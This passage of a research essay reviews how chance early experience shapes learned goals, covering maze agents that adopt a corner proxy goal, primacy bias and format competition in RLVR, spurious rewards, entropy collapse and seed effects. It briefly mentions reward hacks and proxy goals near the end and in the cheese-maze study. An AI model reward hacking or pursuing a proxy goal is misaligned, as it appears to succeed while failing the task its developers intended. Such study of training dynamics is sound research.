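Critics of shard theory reply that reward will remove most of the effects of chance events in an agent's training. As the agent trains on more varied tasks, fewer features accompany the reward every time, and training penalises a preference for any feature that doesn't.

Brown and Young's model shows how this could happen when a distractor is present. While the agent is still learning, the goal's features gain value in proportion to 1 − P(goal), and the distractor's features lose value in proportion to P(distractor), where P is the probability that the agent goes to that object. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red ring. Red belongs to both objects, so its value changes in proportion to

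1 − P(goal) − P(distractor)

which is the probability that the agent reaches neither. Once the agent nearly always reaches one of the two objects, red almost stops gaining value, while cross keeps gaining and ring keeps losing. The correction depends on the agent's mistakes, however. If it rarely goes to the distractor, the distractor's features lose little value.

Another reason to expect history to matter less is simplicity bias, the tendency of learning to favour simple solutions. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, studied this with Bayesian learning, an idealised method that assigns a probability to every possible setting of a network's weights and updates those probabilities as data arrive. They proved that, for environments meeting certain conditions, it favours policies for which

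nG + λ ln n

is small. Here n is the number of trajectories, G is the regret (how far the policy's return falls short of the best possible), and λ measures the policy's complexity. Because n grows much faster than ln n, complexity matters most when data are scarce and regret matters most when they are plentiful. If a simple policy has a regret 0.01 higher than a complex one but a λ that is 5 lower, the complex policy overtakes it after about 4,200 trajectories.

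They then trained an agent by ordinary gradient descent to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it reliably headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each change of policy, and measured complexity rose. The agent began with something like a proxy goal, reaching the corner, and later gave it up.

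This is a clear counterexample to the idea that early tendencies always become entrenched. But in most episodes, going to the corner and going to the cheese earned different rewards, and the agent kept finding cheese elsewhere. Elliott and colleagues also leave open how closely gradient descent follows the Bayesian theory, so the results match their predictions but don't prove that simplicity caused the stages.

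When two correlates always occur together, the policies that follow them have equal regret, so the same formula distinguishes them only by complexity, and more data make the simpler one even more likely. This preference for simplicity would make agents more alike, but it would not make them pursue the intended goal.

If the two policies are also equally simple, the formula does not determine which one the agent learns, though smaller terms that it omits could. On a black background, detecting a line through the red channel is probably about as simple as detecting it through the green channel, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents split about evenly there. Textured backgrounds may make one channel easier to use, and the agents agreed more on those. Simplicity bias is therefore compatible with sensitivity to the seed, as long as chance matters most when no solution is much simpler than the others.

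### From chance experience to a lasting goal

Chance events early in training can fix an agent's goal through the data loop only if several steps occur in sequence, and some of those steps have stronger evidence than others.

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Changing only the seed can change the final preference | Shown | Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents split between red and green lines |
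| An earlier goal can affect what an agent values later | Shown for goals the researchers chose | Brown and Young's two-stage agents |
| This happens because familiar features leave the network less to learn | Inferred | Blocking, and a model that predicts preferences without simulating exploration |
| Chance in early experience, and not just in the initial weights, can decide the first preference | Untested | The seed changed weights and mazes together |
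| The preference leads a deep network to collect data that strengthen it, when the alternatives are equally rewarding | Untested | Neither maze experiment offered such a choice in training |
| The preference survives later training that penalises it | Contradicted in one case | Elliott and colleagues' agent gave up the corner |

A small change to Brown and Young's mazes could test the missing link in the data loop, whether agents' own choices strengthen their early preference. After training agents to reach a blue diamond, researchers could put a blue diamond and a red cross in every second-stage maze, with the same reward for each. A comparison group would train in mazes with only one of the two objects, each appearing half the time. Both groups would start with the same preference, but only the first could act on it. If the first group ended up with a much stronger preference for blue diamonds,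 the agents' own choices would be the likely cause. Repeating the experiment with agents that start with only a slight preference, produced by chance, would show whether the loop can also turn that preference into a lasting goal.

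## Early preferences in the reinforcement learning of language models

A maze agent begins with random weights, so its first preference is largely accidental. But a language model begins reinforcement learning with habits from its earlier training text, such as working out sums in words or in computer code. These habits determine which answers the model tries first, and therefore which ones can earn a reward.

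### Rewards for answers a program can check

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In its first stage of training, called pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in existing text. Developers can then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which sets tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works as follows:

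1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, for example 16.
2. A program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0.
3. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

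If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. So a wrong answer doesn't become more likely just because the model wrote it, whereas it could with the committal updates in the bandit. But if all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in only about 15% of groups of 16.

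### Pretraining as early experience

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that models rely too much on what they learned in pretraining, so RLVR mainly improves them on problems they already handle well. This stretches the term "primacy bias", which Nikishin and colleagues used for agents that overfit to their own first experiences. Here the early data is the pretraining text, and GRPO has no replay buffer to oversample.

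They first tested the idea on handwritten digits, where they could control the pretraining. The i-th most common digit appeared with a frequency proportional to

i^(−β)

With β = 1.2, the most common digit makes up about 41% of the data and the rarest about 2.6%. They then trained the network with GRPO, rewarding it for naming the right digit, and measured coverage, the share of images for which at least one of several guesses was right. Coverage shrank in pretrained networks but not in networks that started with random weights. Training mostly on rare digits raised coverage at first, but coverage later fell as the network forgot the common ones. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

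This experiment doesn't separate the network loop from the data loop. A network with random weights guesses all the digits fairly often, so it soon earns rewards for each of them. A network that has hardly seen a particular digit seldom guesses it, so it seldom earns a reward for it. It could learn that digit slowly for lack of rewards, even if its features could easily change.

For language models, coverage is usually the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts:

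1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance of success on each attempt. With 128 attempts, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 72% chance of solving the problem at least once. If its success rate falls to 0.1%, that chance is only 12%. Raising the success rate on an easy problem from 50% to 90% makes almost no difference to coverage, so a model can become more accurate on average while its coverage shrinks.

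Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, for 512 steps on different sets of maths problems. They ranked the problems by how often the model solved them after a preliminary round of RLVR and left out those it never solved. The table gives percentage coverage on three tests with 128 attempts per problem.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
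| None (the original model) | 68.77 | 53.91 | 94.31 |
| All | 67.87 | 48.83 | 93.24 |
| Easy | 66.38 | 49.18 | 92.47 |
| Hard | 69.87 | 52.98 | 94.51 |

Training on easy problems lowered coverage on every test, while training on hard ones raised it slightly on two. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and a gain of 0.2 points on MATH-500 is one problem. On a second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on hard problems lowered OlympiadBench coverage from 61.01% to 57.8%, though training on all problems lowered it much further, to 50.36%. The evidence that training on hard problems reduces coverage less is therefore stronger than the evidence that it expands what a model can do.

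When the researchers extended the hard training to 2,048 steps, overall coverage fell, but coverage of problems the original model had never solved kept rising. They attribute the overall decline to the model forgetting how to solve easier problems.

They also tested whether RLVR changes a model's features or only adjusts how it uses them. If the features barely change, a linear approximation should predict the trained model's outputs:

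f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ and θ are the weights before and after training, and ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. For four published models trained with reinforcement learning, the KL divergence between the real model and its approximation ranged from 0.04 to 0.13. For two models trained on written examples, it was 12.7 and 17.9.

This resembles Lyle and colleagues' account of networks that fit new data without learning new features. But a linear approximation works for any sufficiently small change in the weights, so the result may only mean that reinforcement learning had changed these models' weights slightly. It doesn't prove that the weights couldn't have changed more. The approximation began to break down when the researchers trained longer on hard problems.

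### Competition between answer formats

Most language models have undisclosed pretraining data, which makes it hard to trace where a behaviour came from. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters. The pretraining mixture included up to three collections of solved maths problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions in two recognisable styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. They then used PPO to train the models on grade-school maths problems and tracked the format of the answers.

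One format nearly always became dominant. A small model pretrained on all three collections switched to TinyGSM's format within its first pass through the problems. Its accuracy also rose most during that pass. Later in training, the share of problems it could solve in 64 attempts fell slightly.

The winning format was usually the one with which the model was most accurate at the start, but there were exceptions. In one experiment, a model was trained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1. Before reinforcement learning, it used the OpenMathInstruct1 format for 62% of its answers and TinyGSM's for 28%, but TinyGSM's format was more accurate and won. With eight copies, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM's format was again more accurate, but the OpenMathInstruct1 format won. The second model ended up less accurate than the first.

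Extra practice could let a more common format overtake a more accurate one, but practice alone does not explain why the two models differed, because their initial shares were so similar. A difference in what they had learned about each format probably mattered, though chance during reinforcement learning could also have contributed.

The preferred format also depended on model size. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three collections came to prefer ordinary language, even though this was its least common format at the start and was less accurate than TinyGSM's format. Training therefore does not always settle on the most common format or the most accurate one.

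Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, which trains a model on its own correct answers. Each new round used answers from the latest model but restarted training from the original pretrained weights, which resembles a reset that keeps the data. The model shifted only mildly towards one format, perhaps because each restart undid the accumulated changes to its weights, but it was also less accurate than with PPO.

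### Training on random rewards

Even random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habit. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each answer a 50% chance of a reward, whether or not it was correct. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

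Much of this gain appears to come from a behavior called code reasoning, in which the model writes Python code as part of its answer and predicts the code's output without running it. The model did this in 65% of its answers before training and in up to 95.6% after training on random rewards. Before training, its accuracy was 60.9% when it used code and much lower when it did not (28.0% in the paper's text, 35.0% in its table).

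The researchers tested whether using code caused the improvement. Making the model begin each answer by saying it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same instruction lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't normally use code, by 21.6 points. The researchers also rewarded any answer that put its result in the required box and contained no Python. This brought no improvement, whereas rewarding the box alone had raised accuracy by 13.8 points. However, code cannot explain the whole improvement, because rewarding wrong answers still helped on MATH-500 when the researchers excluded Python.

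Random rewards nearly always failed to help models from other families. Part of Qwen's gain may also come from an unsuitable starting prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a related online article by the same researchers, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone raised the model's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points.

Shao and colleagues attribute the steady growth of code reasoning under random rewards to clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on how far an update can change each token's probability. Random rewards alone might be expected to make preferences drift by chance, without favouring the more common habit, because every habit earns the same on average.

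Suppose clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability further once it has risen by 20%. A token at 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% can never reach it, because the limit would be 108%. Clipping therefore restrains increases in rare tokens but not in very common ones, which can favour what the model already tends to do even when rewards carry no information. In runs without clipping, code reasoning did not show the same increase over 650 steps, and accuracy rose or fell depending on the seed.

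Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in reinforcement learning to data contamination, meaning that models had already seen the test problems. This is consistent with Shao and colleagues' own results. Random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy by 10.2 points on a 2024 maths competition. On the 2025 competition, whose problems postdate the model's training data, the changes in accuracy from all the substitutes for correct rewards ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points.

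According to Mao, Yu and colleagues' *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers another explanation, in which a more accurate model benefits because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. Mao and colleagues tested whether this was enough to explain the benefit by giving two learners the same answers and the same random rewards.

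The learners were two checkpoints (saved states) of the language model OLMo-2. One came from the end of its main pretraining, and the other came after 5 billion more tokens of selected data. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers to arithmetic problems. Both then trained on each set for 500 updates, with 16 pairs of learners per set.

| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Accuracy before | Average gain | Highest final accuracy |
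|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

Because the answers and rewards were the same, the different outcomes must come from the learners. What each network had learned in pretraining determined how much it could gain from those answers and rewards. The result is also evidence against a pure data-loop explanation, since neither learner could influence its data during training.

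Chance still mattered a great deal. When the later checkpoint was trained on the earlier one's answers, one run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, accounting for over 90% of the total gain across all 16 runs. In another experiment, where the later checkpoint generated its own answers during training, four of eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the average gain was 26.8 points. At other checkpoints from the same stage of training, the average change was as low as −11.8 points.

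Mao and colleagues created their own arithmetic problems, so memorised test answers are unlikely to explain all the gains. They suggest that random updates sometimes strengthen useful behaviour that a model can already produce but rarely does. But they measured accuracy, so their results do not show whether the models in successful runs adopted different strategies.

### Entropy collapse

As a model comes to favour one way of answering, its answers become less varied and its entropy falls. Researchers call a rapid fall entropy collapse. It can be a form of the data loop, in which reinforcing one method makes it more common, so other methods appear less often and have fewer chances to be rewarded. A method that a model uses in 10% of its answers will be missing from about 19% of groups of 16 answers. If its share falls to 1%, it will be missing from about 85%.

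As a model learns to avoid mistakes, its outputs become less varied, so a fall in entropy is not always harmful. It is harmful when the model stops trying methods that would eventually have worked better. *Exploration vs Exploitation* warns that training can settle on low-entropy solutions that are not the best available.

Researchers also disagree about when the variety of a model's outputs shrinks. In *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased variety when they applied it directly to pretraining checkpoints, and reduced it only after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Zhao and colleagues saw one format come to dominate the outputs without a separate fine-tuning stage, but their pretraining data contained millions of example answers, which may explain the difference.

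A language model that acts in an environment can vary its wording without varying its actions. *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studied agents that do household tasks in a simulated home (ALFWorld) and buy products in a simulated online shop (WebShop). These agents usually write out their reasoning before choosing an action. Zhang and Zhang found that this reasoning made the agents' choice of action less varied, because different lines of thought often led to the same action.

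In the first stage of training, their remedy, ActRe, has the agent choose an action before writing its reasoning. It then restores the usual order. They compared ActRe with ordinary GRPO, with a higher sampling temperature (which makes unlikely tokens more likely) and with an entropy bonus. The table gives success rates for models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
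|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73% | 78% | 57% | 65% |
| Higher temperature | 75% | 80% | 56% | 63% |
| Entropy bonus | 78% | 82% | 60% | 66% |
| ActRe | 83% | 86% | 64% | 69% |

The entropy bonus improved results by one to five points, while a higher temperature helped in one environment and hurt in the other. ActRe did best in this comparison. But in a separate test, GRPO agents that wrote no reasoning reached 83.6% and 86.8% on ALFWorld, about the same as ActRe. ActRe's main advantage may therefore be that it keeps the reasoning, which Zhang and Zhang say helps agents with unfamiliar tasks.

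Another common remedy penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy saved before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. The best policy under this objective gives an answer y to a problem x a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β)

where π_ref is the reference model and r is the reward. If two answers earn the same reward, their relative probabilities stay as they were in the reference model. The penalty therefore opposes drift between equally good habits, which the reward alone does not. But it gives way easily when rewards differ. With β = 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the better answer by about 22,000.

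When Zhao and colleagues raised the weight of this penalty from 0.001 to 0.01, the model kept some ordinary-language answers alongside the dominant code format. Its accuracy on a single attempt was about the same, and its success rate over 64 attempts no longer declined.

A fixed reference model can also hold back useful changes. ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs, periodically replaces the reference with a more recent copy of the model being trained. Nguyen and colleagues cite ProRL as evidence that long training can expand what models can do in less familiar domains, but that evidence does not isolate the effect of replacing the reference.

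Unlike the resets of Nikishin and colleagues, replacing the reference leaves the trained model's habits in place. This could help the model keep learning, but it might also make an accidental early preference harder to undo. Suppose a model drifts from using code in 60% of its answers to using it in 80%, with no difference in reward. The original reference would pull it back towards 60%, whereas a new reference copied from the drifted model would hold it at 80%.

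### Early data that the model did not choose

Early training can also affect later learning even when the model doesn't influence its data. Harwani and Zheng (2026) first showed this with small image classifiers in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*. Some networks began with 30,000 updates on images with random labels, while others began with the correct labels. All the networks then received 120,000 more updates, three-quarters of them with correct labels. The narrow networks that started with random labels ended up less accurate, even though they had largely forgotten those labels. The starting labels made little difference to the accuracy of wide networks.

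They then pretrained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. During the first half of training, the models read either English or another kind of text (code, maths, German or Finnish). In the second half, every model read a mixture of 75% English and 25% of the other text. At all three sizes, models that had started with the other text were worse at predicting English at the end of training.

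Models that started with English were also trained on more of it, which weakens this evidence that order matters. English made up 87.5% of their text, but only 37.5% of the text for the others. Harwani and Zheng argue that each half of training was long enough for learning to level off. But their largest model was trained on only about 1.4 billion bytes of text, which is little for a billion parameters, so some of the gap may come from training on less English. The image experiment is more convincing because the amount of training on correct labels differed much less.

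Replacing 30% of updates throughout training with samples of the English text reduced the gap and improved the models' average performance on both kinds of text. When developers know what data will come later, mixing it into early training may be simpler than trying to restore a network's ability to learn afterwards.

In these experiments, the network's outputs don't affect the data it later trains on, so early training must have had its effect by changing the network itself. In RLVR, a model could start with a similar handicap from pretraining and then make it worse by rarely producing the answers it most needs to learn from.

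### Changing only the random seed

Comparing two pretrained models does not show how much chance matters in reinforcement learning, because the models began with different habits. Some of those differences might come from chance in pretraining. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token predictions of language models pretrained with different seeds. During pretraining, the predictions became more alike and then less alike. They became more alike again in the larger models but not in the smaller ones. Predictions of rare words remained less consistent than those of common words. Two models could therefore make similar predictions on average but differ in an uncommon habit that reinforcement learning later amplifies.

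None of these studies establishes that changing only the reinforcement learning seed can change which strategy a model settles on. That includes reward hacks, which are strategies that earn reward without doing the intended task. Mao and colleagues found large differences in accuracy between runs, as did Shao and colleagues without clipping, but both used random rewards. Feng and colleagues come closer, because their language models varied widely in how often they admitted failure, but admitting failure earned no reward.

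Researchers could run a direct test with the models in *Echo Chamber*. They could pretrain one small model on two answer formats, adjust the mixture until the model used both about equally often and with about equal accuracy, and then repeat the reinforcement learning with 20 different seeds. If some runs settled on one format and some on the other, the seed would have determined the strategy. A branching test like the one proposed for maze agents would then show when the choice became fixed.
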